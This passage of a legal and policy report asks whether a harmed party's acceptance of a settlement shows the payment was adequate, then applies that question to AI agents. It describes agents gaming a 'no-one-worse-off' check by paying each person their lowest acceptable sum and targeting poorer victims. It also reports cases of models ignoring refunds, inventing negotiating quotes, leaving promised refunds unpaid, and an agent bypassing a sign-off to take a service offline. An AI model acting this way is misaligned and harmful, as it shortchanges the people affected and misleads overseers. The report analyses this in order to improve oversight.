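All three premises of the inference from acceptance to adequacy fail in Nery's case. She needed the cash, she did not know how badly she was hurt or what she could claim, and she had been misled about whose side the adjuster was on. Many people who accept too little have only one of these problems, and a court using the Alberta test would probably enforce their releases.

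By contrast, the appeal court upheld the release in *Downer v. Pitcher*, a 2017 case from Newfoundland and Labrador. Mondaq's *Downer v Pitcher, 2017 NLCA 13* reports that Pitcher felt fine after a collision and signed a release without reading all of it, believing it covered only her car and lost income. Her symptoms appeared about seven months later. The trial judge set the release aside as unconscionable, but Stewart McKelvey, another law firm, notes that the appeal court was unanimous in restoring it.

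In a 2020 case about the arbitration clause in Uber's contract with its drivers, Canada's Supreme Court made the test for unconscionability easier to meet. Alberta and Ontario had used the four-part test for many years (*Uber v. Heller and Unconscionability*, 2020). The Supreme Court found that test "unduly narrow" and now requires only unequal bargaining power and an improvident bargain that results from it (York University, *No “Rule of Uber*, 2020). The bargain need not be grossly unfair, but courts still judge it as it stood when the parties made it (Girgis, 2020).

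A Canadian who signed a release in Nery's position today would therefore not need to prove that the adjuster knew of her difficulties. The same payment for the same injury could have been safe from challenge in 2019 and open to challenge in 2021, even though it was no less adequate.

British Columbia's courts have come closer to testing adequacy. BC Injury Law's *setting aside a settlement* reproduces a judge's summary of the law, under which an insurer can save a settlement made on unequal terms by showing that it was fair and reasonable. That requires someone to value the claim. But a harmed party who bargained on equal terms does not get that valuation, even if she settled for half her loss because a trial would have been expensive and her case was uncertain.

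### The releases after the Mariana dam collapse

The largest current dispute over releases arises from the collapse of the Fundão dam in Brazil in November 2015. The collapse spilled more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste, killed 19 people and polluted the River Doce all the way to the sea. O'Farrell (2025), in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor*, records that over 600,000 claimants have sued in London against BHP, the mining group that half-owned the company running the dam. Many had already accepted money under Brazilian compensation schemes, and BHP argued that the terms of those settlements barred them from claiming again.

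In November 2025 the judge held BHP liable for damage caused by the collapse and ruled on how to interpret a sample of the releases. Her later judgment on costs, O'Farrell (2026), in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, summarises the outcome. Brazil's consumer protection code does not apply, because the people who settled were not in a consumer relationship with the companies that paid them. The general rules of the Civil Code apply instead. Article 423 of that code gives signers some help by requiring courts to read ambiguous terms in a standard-form contract in favour of the side that did not write it.

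Even with that help, the releases are not easy to escape. The judge described "strong (but rebuttable) presumptions" in BHP's favour on what the releases mean and whether they are enforceable. She reduced the costs BHP must pay for the first trial by 10 percent, partly because it had done well on this issue. Disputes about individual releases must wait for a second trial. BHP asked for permission to appeal at a hearing in December 2025.

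These presumptions don't show whether the payments were large enough. A fisherman might lose $30,000 worth of catches and settle for $5,000. If his release is valid, the court will dismiss his claim without valuing the catches. The court will have to work out what he lost if the release is invalid or if he had never signed one. A court that ruled most of the releases valid would therefore not examine whether most of the payments were adequate.

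### Settlements that a judge must approve

Courts review two kinds of settlement without waiting for someone to complain, and the first is the settlement of a child's claim. A child can usually repudiate a contract, so a release she signs does not protect the payer. Dobbs describes the parents' indemnifying release, which insurers invented to get around this. The parents give up their own claims and promise to repay the insurer if the child ever sues. This discourages the family from suing, even though no court has reviewed the sum.

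It is safer for everyone to ask a judge to approve the settlement. The judge's approval should be better evidence of adequacy than a signature, because someone outside the bargain has considered the amount. But the judge depends on information from the two sides, and by then both want approval.

In Illinois in 1961, hospital staff found a baby on the floor beside his crib with a fractured skull. A year later, his father swore that the boy was "well and normal". The family's lawyer told the court that he had spoken to the doctor and thought the offer was adequate, and the judge approved a $1,500 settlement. About half went to medical and legal expenses. When the boy was four or five, his father noticed that his coordination was poor, and specialists found that the fall had damaged his brain and left him with a permanent intellectual disability. In 1979, an appeals court held that the family's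 evidence proved a shared mistake. It overturned a judgment for the hospital and sent the case back so that both sides could add evidence about the mistake. Everyone at the original hearing seems to have been honest, but the approved sum was far too small.

The judge who approved David Spaulding's settlement did not know that Spaulding had an aortic aneurysm. The Minnesota Supreme Court later agreed that the trial court could cancel the settlement. Once both sides had jointly asked the court to approve a minor's settlement, the court needed the medical facts the defence knew.

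The second kind is the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Class members may never have met the lawyers who settle their claims, and in most class actions for money, a settlement binds everyone who does not opt out. Under Federal Rule 23, an American judge may therefore approve a settlement only after finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

A settlement can be "adequate" here without fully compensating people, because the rule directs the judge to consider the costs, risks and delay of a trial and appeal. Suppose a thousand people are in Helen's position, each with a loss of $100,000 and an expected award worth about $51,800 today. A judge could properly approve $52,000 each, which would leave each person $48,000 short of their loss.

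Judges also consider how the class reacted, and they disagree about what silence means. In 1990 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia thought that a class of 281 people "strongly" favoured a settlement because only 29 of them had objected. Five years later the same court reviewed a settlement with owners of General Motors pickup trucks, who had claimed that the fuel tanks could catch fire in a side collision. Each owner would get a 1,000-dollar coupon towards a new GM truck, which is worth little to someone who cannot afford one. About 6,500 of the nearly six million owners objected. The court refused to treat the low number of objections as support, and it threw out the approval.

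The sceptics have the better argument where each person's stake is small. If a settlement leaves someone 40 dollars short, and an objection has a 1 percent chance of winning her the difference, writing one is worth 40 cents to her. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission studied class-action settlements that required a claim form, and found that in the median case only 9 percent of the people notified had sent one in. People who do not fill in a form to collect money are unlikely to write to a judge about the terms.

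A lack of objections is more informative when the class members are pension funds with millions at stake and their own lawyers. Even in a consumer case, the number of objections could be useful if judges compared it with the number in similar settlements. Even an objection rate of 0.1 percent would be a warning if adequate settlements of the same kind usually drew 0.01 percent.

Outside these two areas, a court that enforces a release has decided only that the signer did not prove the bargain was bad enough to undo. Suppose a judge in a state that requires clear and convincing evidence thinks it 60 percent likely that the adjuster lied to Patty about her toe. The judge will still enforce her release, so enforcement does not show that she was fully compensated. If she does prove the lie, Dobbs explains, the whole question of damages reopens. Patty would then have to prove Don's negligence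 and her damages, and a jury could still decide that fifty dollars had been enough.

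## What changes when an AI agent obtains the acceptance

A court can enforce a release without assuming that the payment was adequate, but someone who oversees an AI agent might make that assumption. Suppose the agent must leave no one worse off, and the overseer checks this by asking whether everyone the agent harmed has accepted a payment. The cheapest way for the agent to pass the check is to offer each person just enough to get them to accept.

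Suppose the agent manages a building project and closes the streets outside three shops, which costs each shopkeeper 10,000 dollars in profit. Ana has a strong claim and a lawyer. Ben has a good claim but would have to wait years for the money. Cleo has no records to prove what she lost, and her rent is due. The agent works out the smallest payment each would accept and offers it.

| | Loss | Acceptance threshold and payment | Shortfall |
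|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Ben | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Cleo | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Total | 30,000 | 13,500 | 16,500 |

The agent spends 13,500 dollars and truthfully reports 100 percent acceptance. The shopkeepers are still 16,500 dollars short, more than half of what they lost. An agent that paid them the full 30,000 dollars would have reported the same acceptance rate.

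This can happen without the agent intending to cheat anyone. If its training rewards accepted settlements and subtracts the amount paid, low offers will score better than high ones as long as people keep accepting them, and the reward does not rise when a payment gets closer to the loss. The considerate agents that Alamdari and colleagues designed had a related weakness, since they gained nothing by leaving a margin of safety. But those agents at least aimed at their own estimate of the loss, while this one aims at the threshold for acceptance, which in Cleo's case is a twentieth of the loss.

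### Choosing whom to harm

If the agent needs to close only one of the three streets, it can also choose whom to pay. All three closures do the same damage, but closing Cleo's street costs the agent 500 dollars and closing Ana's costs 9,000. If the agent chose Cleo's, an overseer who measured harm by the payments would conclude that it had chosen the least harmful closure.

The acceptance test can also increase total harm. Suppose each closure would save the project 6,000 dollars and cost a shopkeeper 10,000. An agent that had to compensate the shopkeepers in full would leave all three streets open, but an agent that needs only their acceptance will close two.

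| Street | Saving to the project | Payment needed | Net gain to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 6,000 | 9,000 | −3,000 |
| Ben's | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Cleo's | 6,000 | 500 | 5,500 |

The project comes out 7,500 dollars ahead, while Ben and Cleo are 15,500 dollars short between them. When the project next needs to close a street, Cleo's will again be the cheapest to close, and she may be even less able to refuse after losing 9,500 dollars the first time.

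Companies face the same temptation when the people they harm cannot easily sue. But an AI agent's low payment also counts as evidence that the agent harmed nobody on balance.

### Cases so far

There is no well-known case of an AI agent that harmed people and then negotiated compensation with them on its own. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because private settlements seldom reach the news. Agents do harm outsiders. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug but bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent. It is unclear what such people usually receive, but Xiao and colleagues found some form of remedy in only 15 percent of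 the AI incidents they reviewed.

Simulations suggest how an agent might treat people it owes money. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Customers demand refunds, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the headline score is the money the agent has at the end. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a competitive version. In one run, its reasoning was that ignoring refund emails saved money and carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so a model can pay refunds and do well on a test that gives no credit for them.

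Requiring customers' acceptance would at least have stopped Opus 5 from ignoring them, but it would not have given the model a reason to pay more than the smallest refund each customer would agree to.

Some evidence suggests that current models bargain gently. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, summarises an experiment in which people and language models played bargaining games with several players. The models made cautious proposals that the other side usually accepted, while people conceded less and were refused more often. A high acceptance rate can therefore come from generous offers as well as from well-targeted low ones. Training that rewarded getting acceptances for less money would make models less generous, but the acceptance rate might not change.

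### Learning what each person would take

To pay the three shopkeepers only 13,500 dollars, the agent has to know each one's threshold. If it knew the three figures but not whose they were, it would have to offer each shopkeeper 9,000 dollars to get everyone to accept. It would then spend 27,000 dollars and leave them 3,000 short in total. Personal data that shows whose threshold is whose is therefore worth up to 13,500 dollars to the agent, all of which would otherwise have gone to Ben and Cleo.

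Insurance commentators were discussing this use of data before today's AI agents existed. In *Big Data, Insurance Pricing & Claims Settlement* (2019), the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum described instant automated offers based on what a consumer's personal data suggested that person was likely to accept. He listed vehicles, home sensors and wearable devices as sources of the data. He criticizes the practice, so his description does not establish how many insurers had adopted it.

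Insurance Thought Leadership's *Most Controversial Claims Innovation* calls the practice "claims optimization". An insurer could vary the speed of a cash payment as well as its size, which would work particularly well on someone like Rosa, who is living on a credit card. The article argues that this exploits an imbalance of information and economic power, and rejects the defence that there is nothing wrong with offering less to a claimant who is prepared to take it. That defence treats acceptance as evidence that the offer was adequate, but the insurer chose the offer because it predicted that the claimant would accept it.

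Software already helps insurers value and settle claims. FICO's *Optimization and Automation Point the Way for Insurance Claims*, a sales pitch from an analytics company, says that top-performing insurers now automate their claims management partly or fully. An older system called Colossus estimates the value of injury claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2012) quoted Romano, a Colossus expert at the insurer Allstate for almost ten years, as saying that such systems could "dial down claims' payments to thousands of consumers at a time". IRMI's *Hazards of Relying on Computer Technology in Claim Settlements* describes similar allegations from a lawsuit and the seller's position that the software makes estimates more consistent.

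Consistency could protect people like Rosa, because a program that values only the injury would offer her and Helen the same amount, however badly Rosa needed the cash. That amount can still be wrong for both of them. IRMI's *In Search of Standards for Totaled Auto Claims Software* reports that a Texas driver, Basit Mian, sued the insurer Progressive, alleging that its software had undervalued his wrecked car by $2,073.24. A driver can check an estimate like that against the prices of similar cars, but it is much harder for someone to find out that an offer was low because a model predicted she would take it.

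Researchers are beginning to study this kind of advantage. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two language-model agents bargain over a single item. In one condition, one agent learns the other's exact acceptance threshold, which bargaining researchers call a reservation value, while the other learns nothing. A payer with good enough data about Cleo would be in the informed agent's position.

### Persuading people to accept less

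An agent can also lower a threshold by changing what the harmed party believes. Helen would refuse anything below 36,830 dollars because she thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning 100,000 in court. If an agent persuades her that the chance is only 40 percent, she will accept as little as about 19,550, even though her injury and her legal position have not changed.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how persuasive AI systems are. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Some talked to an AI model and others to human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral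 conversation, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real one-pound bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude by 21.3 pence.

The AI models' advantage on policy questions seems to have come from the amount of information they provided. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Helen would have little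 chance of checking dozens of claims about how courts treat injuries like hers before the conversation ended.

Among the people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring in politics, where people can change their minds before the next election, but a release remains binding after the persuasion has worn off. A right to cancel within a week could help Helen if most of the effect disappears within a few days, but the follow-up came too late to show whether it does.

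Asking her how the conversation went might not reveal the problem either. People in the donation experiment rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. If an overseer added a satisfaction score to the acceptance test, an agent trained to win approval could do well on both by being pleasant while offering too little.

These experiments did not involve compensation. Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from giving up a claim worth thousands, and the AI was not speaking for someone who had injured the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators and salespeople might do better than the human persuaders they tested. The results make it plausible that an agent could talk people into low settlements, but they do not show how much less people would accept.

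### Thousands of settlements

Most people settle very few injury claims and have little chance to learn from their mistakes, but an agent that handles thousands can learn from every refusal. Suppose 1,000 people have similar losses. The agent offers 3,000 dollars to the first ten, and all of them accept. It offers 2,000 to the next ten, who also accept. When it offers 1,000 to another ten, half refuse, so it raises its offer to those five until they agree, then starts everyone else at about 1,500. All 1,000 people may eventually accept, and unless the agent also reports the refused offers, the overseer sees only a 100 percent acceptance rate.

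Small underpayments also add up when an agent handles thousands of settlements. An agent that takes 200 dollars off each of 50,000 settlements saves its owner 10 million dollars, and very few people would hire a lawyer over 200 dollars. A human adjuster could underpay one person in the same way, but would need an enormous staff to do it to 50,000.

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that ordinary monitoring and enforcement may not work for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. Andon Labs, which runs real vending machines with AI agents, reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its staff could check almost every customer interaction by hand because the network was still small. Reading 50,000 settlement conversations at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four to five people. An organisation that saves 10 million dollars could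 afford that, but reading the conversations would not by itself show what the harmed people had lost.

### Who keeps the record

The court that cancelled William Munnis's release heard from Munnis, the adjuster, a doctor and a nurse. If an agent negotiates a settlement by text, the overseer could have a complete transcript, which is better than anyone's memory. But the agent may decide what goes into the file, or write the summary that the overseer reads instead of the transcript.

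Even a complete transcript can mislead someone who reads nothing else. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulated customer who asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to the refund but did not pay it. The complaint would look settled in the transcript, and only the payment records would show that the customer received nothing.

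A false statement can also look ordinary in a transcript. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers in the vending simulation. An agent settling with Cleo could similarly tell her, falsely, that Ana and Ben had each accepted 400 dollars. Someone reading Cleo's file would see nothing wrong unless they also read Ana's and Ben's.

### Project Deal

Harmed parties could also use their own agents, so that AI represents both sides. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this arrangement on ordinary sales. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then made offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

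Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every employee had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees did not know which model they had.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price received for an item | $2.68 higher |
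| Price paid for an item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | About two more |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a seven-point scale | 0.22 points higher, which could be chance |

These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet the average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals Opus made and 4.06 for deals Haiku made, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

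Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings alone are not strong evidence of this. If the scale ran from unfair to the buyer to unfair to the seller, a Haiku user's ratings of bad purchases and bad sales could cancel out in the average. The employees' rankings of their overall results are more convincing. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred the one with Haiku. With so few people, that split could be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out a real preference for Opus.

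The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade things like ping-pong balls, and nobody had harmed them. A seller whose agent found no buyer for her bicycle still had the bicycle, whereas Cleo cannot recover her lost profit by refusing an offer. The experiment still gives a reason not to rely on complaints, since someone with a weak agent may never learn what a stronger one would have obtained.

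Better instructions might not make up for a weaker model. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once the analysis accounted for their higher asking prices. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which language models bargain over supply contracts and the researchers separately vary the model's capability, provider and instructions.

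### Agents for harmed parties

Agents could still help harmed parties a great deal, mainly by making claims cheaper to pursue. If an agent gathers the evidence and prepares the case, cutting Helen's cost of claiming from 15,000 dollars to 3,000, her threshold rises from 36,830 to 48,830. People with small losses benefit even more. Without the agent, Helen would have no reason to pursue a claim for less than about 28,900 dollars, but with it she could pursue one for 5,800.

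The payer can use an agent too. If the two sides split the gain from avoiding a trial equally, and using an agent cuts a side's trial costs to 3,000 dollars, Helen's settlement for her 100,000-dollar loss would be as follows.

| | Payer has no agent | Payer has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Helen has no agent | 54,330 | 45,830 |
| Helen has an agent | 60,330 | 51,830 |

Once the payer has an agent, going without one costs Helen 6,000 dollars, so she needs one too. If both have agents, she receives slightly less than if neither did, because the payer now saves less by avoiding a trial. But someone with a small loss, who previously had no usable claim, is much better off. In each of these situations, Helen's payment is well below her loss, because her agent doesn't make her case more certain or quicker.

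An agent could also give people information they lack. It could tell Patty that she can claim lost wages, remind David Spaulding's lawyer to ask for the other side's medical report, or advise Joan to get a scan before she answers. It could also protect people who find it hard to refuse someone face to face, because it can turn down an offer without embarrassment. Many employees in Project Deal liked having an agent, and 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service.

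To represent someone well, though, an agent needs to know things about her that the payer would like to know. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes how a shopping agent's conversation with a seller can reveal the most its user would pay, even if the agent never states the figure. The paper calls this preference leakage. In a settlement, the agent could similarly reveal the least the harmed party would accept. If Rosa's agent knows that her rent is due on Friday, it may keep asking how soon the insurer can pay, and the insurer's agent can infer that she needs the money soon and lower its offer.

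The harmed party may also have the weaker agent. A large company can pay for the best model available, while Cleo might use a free one or one the company offers her. In Project Deal's mixed markets, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The items sold differed between the two groups, so the buyers' models may not explain the whole gap.

If Helen's agent can accept an offer without asking her, the acceptance is also weaker evidence of what she lost, because the agent knows only what she has told it. In Project Deal, the interviews lasted under ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

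## How an overseer could treat these acceptances

Mira repairs used cameras, sells them online and keeps her stock in a shared warehouse. The AI agent that runs the warehouse works under a no-one-worse-off rule. When it gives her packing slots to an urgent hospital order, her cameras cannot ship for a month, and she loses 4,000 dollars, her whole income for that month. The agent offers her 1,500 dollars to release her claim. Mira knows this is less than she lost, but her rent is due and suing would cost more than she could win. She accepts within forty minutes.

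Her full loss is more than 4,000 dollars. The unfilled orders push her cameras down the marketplace's search results, which will cost her another 1,000 dollars over the next six months. The agent has seen this happen to other sellers, but Mira doesn't expect it. She will also miss a yearly camera fair where she meets old friends, and she would want 300 dollars to make up for that. Full compensation is therefore 5,300 dollars, and she is 3,800 short.

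The agent's overseer sees only a delay, a payment and a release signed within the hour. Mira's quick acceptance by itself is weak evidence that the payment was adequate, since she would have accepted 7,000 dollars just as quickly.

### What existing rules require

Mira's release could well be valid even though nobody at the warehouse company read it. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission on trade law, is a template for national statutes on contracts that software makes without human review. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the agent's actions normally count as those of whoever uses it, so the company could not disown an offer merely because it was unexpected. Article 10 prevents the company from excusing a breach of the law by saying that an automated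 system committed it.

The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it leaves in place other grounds for undoing a contract, such as mistake. Under Article 8, which is optional, one side may not rely on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the first side knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. If Mira had used an agent of her own and a fault had made it accept 15 dollars instead of 1,500, the company probably could not hold her to that. But the rule would be little help if her agent had merely bargained badly.

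The parties can agree to replace these rules on attribution and surprises, so standard terms may matter a good deal. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of terms for contracts between businesses, and the European Law Institute has yet to approve it. Mira's warehouse contract might include such terms, but a stranger harmed by an agent would have none to rely on.

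Two omissions from the Model Law matter more for compensation. UNCITRAL considered requiring disclosure about automated systems but left this to other laws. It also considered a rule on how to establish what a party knows when software acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but the commission left the question to judges. The defendants' lawyers in David Spaulding's case knew about his aneurysm, whereas in Mira's case the agent has the data on search results and perhaps no employee has ever looked at them. It is therefore unclear whether the company "knows" what its agent could have told her.

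In the European Union, the AI Act forbids some ways of obtaining a signature. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain two relevant bans:

- An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.
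- An AI system may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the person need not have been misinformed.

Suppose the agent falsely told Mira that other sellers had settled for 400 dollars. That would be a deceptive technique, and the ban could apply even if nobody at the company intended the lie. The European Commission notes that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. The ban covers financial harm, and losing nearly a month's income is plausibly significant for someone in Mira's position.

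The bans are much harder to apply when there is no lie. The guidelines describe deception as presenting false or misleading information, so silence about the search results may not qualify. If Mira is deep in debt, the ban on exploiting vulnerability could protect her, because over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation. The guidelines also give the example of insurance pricing that exploits poorer customers by charging them more, which is very similar to paying poorer people less for the same harm.

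The company could reply that its agent did not distort Mira's behaviour and only worked out what she would sensibly accept. It might also point to personalised advertising, which the guidelines call "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The reply has some force because the European Commission wants national authorities to read the bans narrowly.

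The requirement of significant harm also leaves a gap. The number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each person must be significant too, so an agent that took 200 dollars off each of 50,000 settlements would probably escape the bans. Even where a ban applies, the penalty is a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Mira would not receive her 3,800 dollars from it.

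So an overseer could find that the release is valid and the agent broke no ban, and still not know whether Mira is worse off. The table gives four policies for deciding that. We assume that an independent valuer, whom the company neither chose nor controls, puts her business losses at 5,000 dollars and does not ask about the camera fair.

| Policy | Mira receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Count acceptance as sufficient proof | 1,500 | 3,800 |
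| Require acceptance and an independent valuation | 5,000 | 300 |
| Ignore acceptance and rely on the valuation | 5,000 | 300 |
| Forbid the agent to seek releases | 1,500, and she keeps her claim | 3,800, unless she claims more |

This classification is new, but each policy has a counterpart in existing law. A court that enforces a release treats the signature as final. A judge who approves a child's settlement reviews the sum as well as the family's agreement to it. Britain's whiplash tariff sets compensation without regard to what the claimant would accept. In England, a claimant can receive an interim payment without signing a release.

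### Counting acceptance as proof

This is the cheapest and quickest policy, and it relies on the one person who knows about the camera fair. It is often the only sensible choice for small losses. If an agent delays a parcel by a day and offers the recipient ten dollars, it isn't worth spending 400 dollars to find out whether she needed twelve.

The policy works best when the agent asks before it acts. Suppose it had asked Mira that morning and would have left her packing slots alone if she refused. Refusing would have saved her month's income, so she would have compared the money with the loss itself and turned down 1,500 dollars. Unlike someone signing a climbing gym's waiver, she would be setting a price on a particular loss that she could still prevent. She might still ask too little, because without knowing about the search results she would value her loss at 4,300 dollars and might accept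 4,400, which is 900 too low.

When the agent asks only afterwards, the policy allows any payment that is better than the person's alternatives, however poor those are. It also rewards an agent for harming people like Mira instead of people with lawyers.

### Requiring an independent valuation as well

Two checks are better than one if they fail for different reasons. A valuer who has no rent to pay and is in no hurry can look up what happens to sellers after a month of unfilled orders, while Mira knows about losses that do not appear in any accounts.

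A harmed party's acceptance adds little once the overseer has a good valuation. Suppose a valuer approves 90 percent of adequate payments and 15 percent of inadequate ones, while harmed parties accept 95 percent of adequate payments and 80 percent of inadequate ones. If the two make their mistakes independently and the overseer starts from even odds, the valuer's approval alone raises the probability that a payment was adequate to about 86 percent. The harmed party's acceptance then raises it to about 88 percent.

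| Valuer | Harmed party | Probability of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Not asked | 86% |
| Approves | Accepts | 88% |
| Approves | Refuses | 60% |

A refusal should change the overseer's estimate of the loss far more than an acceptance does, so it is a good reason to value the loss again. An acceptance doesn't reliably reveal what the valuer missed. Mira would accept 5,000 dollars without hesitation because it is far more than she could get by refusing, and the overseer would never learn about the fair that way, though a valuer could learn about it by asking her.

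When this policy goes wrong, it usually blocks a useful action. Suppose an agent wants to close a street for a day to repair a water main. The repair is worth 60,000 dollars to the town and would cost each of 40 shopkeepers 500 dollars. The agent offers each of them 600 dollars, and 39 accept. The town still stands to gain 36,600 dollars, and the last shopkeeper can demand nearly all of it because the repair can't go ahead unless he accepts.

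Nobody has to be greedy for this to go wrong. Some people refuse on principle, and others do not answer messages. If each shopkeeper has a 2 percent chance of refusing even a generous offer, the chance that at least one of the 40 refuses is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

so more than half of such repairs would never happen. The overseer can avoid this by letting a refusal trigger a second valuation without giving the person a veto. That has a cost too, since someone who refuses may have lost more than either valuer believes, and overriding her then leaves her worse off.

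### Relying on valuation alone

If the agent owes Mira the amount the valuer finds, it gains nothing by learning about her debts or persuading her to accept less. It also has no reason to seek out poor people to harm. The building agent would have left all three streets open if it had owed the shopkeepers their full losses.

An outside valuer's main weakness is in measuring personal loss. The amateur violinist would get only the standard sum for a ruined finger, and Mira would get nothing for the fair. The valuer can ask about such losses, but people who know that their answers raise the payment have a reason to exaggerate. Colin Hayward, the factory worker with the bad back, received about nine times his true loss.

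Valuers also make ordinary mistakes. If a valuer's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, paying exactly the estimate leaves about half of all harmed parties short. A valuation that is right on average therefore does not satisfy a no-one-worse-off rule. The agent would have to add a margin $m$. If the valuer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (as a share of the true loss), 95 percent of people receive enough when

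$$1+m = \frac{1}{1-1.645\,\sigma}$$

The margin is about 20 percent if the typical error is 10 percent, and 49 percent if the typical error is 20 percent. In the second case, the agent would have to pay Mira about 7,450 dollars on an estimate of 5,000. At that margin, most people would receive more than they lost, and some worthwhile actions would become too expensive. The margin is this report's own suggestion and does not come from the literature on compensation. A smaller one may be reasonable, but an overseer who chooses it accepts that the agent will leave more people worse off.

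### Forbidding releases

Under this policy, Mira can take the 1,500 dollars within the hour without giving up anything, and she can ask for more if her sales fall later. Accepting in a hurry or without knowing enough therefore does her much less harm, and the agent gains little by pressing her to do so.

But her right to ask for more is worth only what she could get by using it. Among the shopkeepers, the policy would protect Ana, who has a lawyer, far better than Cleo, who has no records of her loss. People who feel that cashing a payment has settled the matter will not ask for more.

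The ban also disadvantages harmed parties who want to settle, because a company that may face the same claim next year will hold back money for it. Suppose the warehouse company would pay Mira 6,000 dollars, more than her full loss, to close the matter for good. The ban prevents her from accepting. One compromise is to allow a release only after an independent valuation, and only for the losses it covered. If the valuer had considered the lost month but not the lower sales afterwards, Mira could sign away her claim for the month and keep her claim for the lower sales.

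An overseer cannot tell from a ban on releases whether 1,500 dollars was enough, so the ban works better alongside a valuation than in place of one.

### Which safeguard repairs which premise

An overseer who wants to give acceptance some weight has to make sure that the harmed party compares the payment with the loss itself (premise 1), knows about the loss and the claim (premise 2), and has the time and freedom to judge (premise 3).

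| Safeguard | What it repairs | Main cost | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of everything the agent knew | Premise 2 | Long documents, and other people's private data | New as a rule for agents; David Spaulding's case shows the need |
| Advice the agent neither chooses nor controls | Premise 2 | Fees | The Horizon inquiry |
| Time to reflect | Premise 3 | Delay for people with bills to pay | US law on age discrimination waivers |
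| Payment without a release | Premise 3, for any later settlement | The payer cannot close the matter | English interim payments |
| Reopening | No premise, but it can correct the payment | The payer must keep money in reserve | The Horizon appeals |
| A valuer separate from the payer | Premise 1, if a refusal leads to a valuation | Fees, and blindness to personal losses | The Horizon inquiry; its use after a refusal is new |

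Making one premise true may achieve nothing if another is still false. If the agent had told Mira about the search results, she would have known she was losing 5,300 dollars instead of 4,300, but she would still have taken the 1,500 because she could not afford to refuse it.

Disclosure helps the overseer more than it helps Mira, particularly if it includes the agent's estimate of the loss. A log in which the agent estimates her business losses at 5,000 dollars and then offers 1,500 is much better evidence of whether the payment was adequate than her signature is. Companies might respond by building agents that never make such estimates, so the overseer should require one before every offer. The harmed party needs a shorter disclosure, since an agent could bury the important fact in 300 pages of records. Kolt argues more generally that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal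 infrastructure, partly to make the agents' activities visible.

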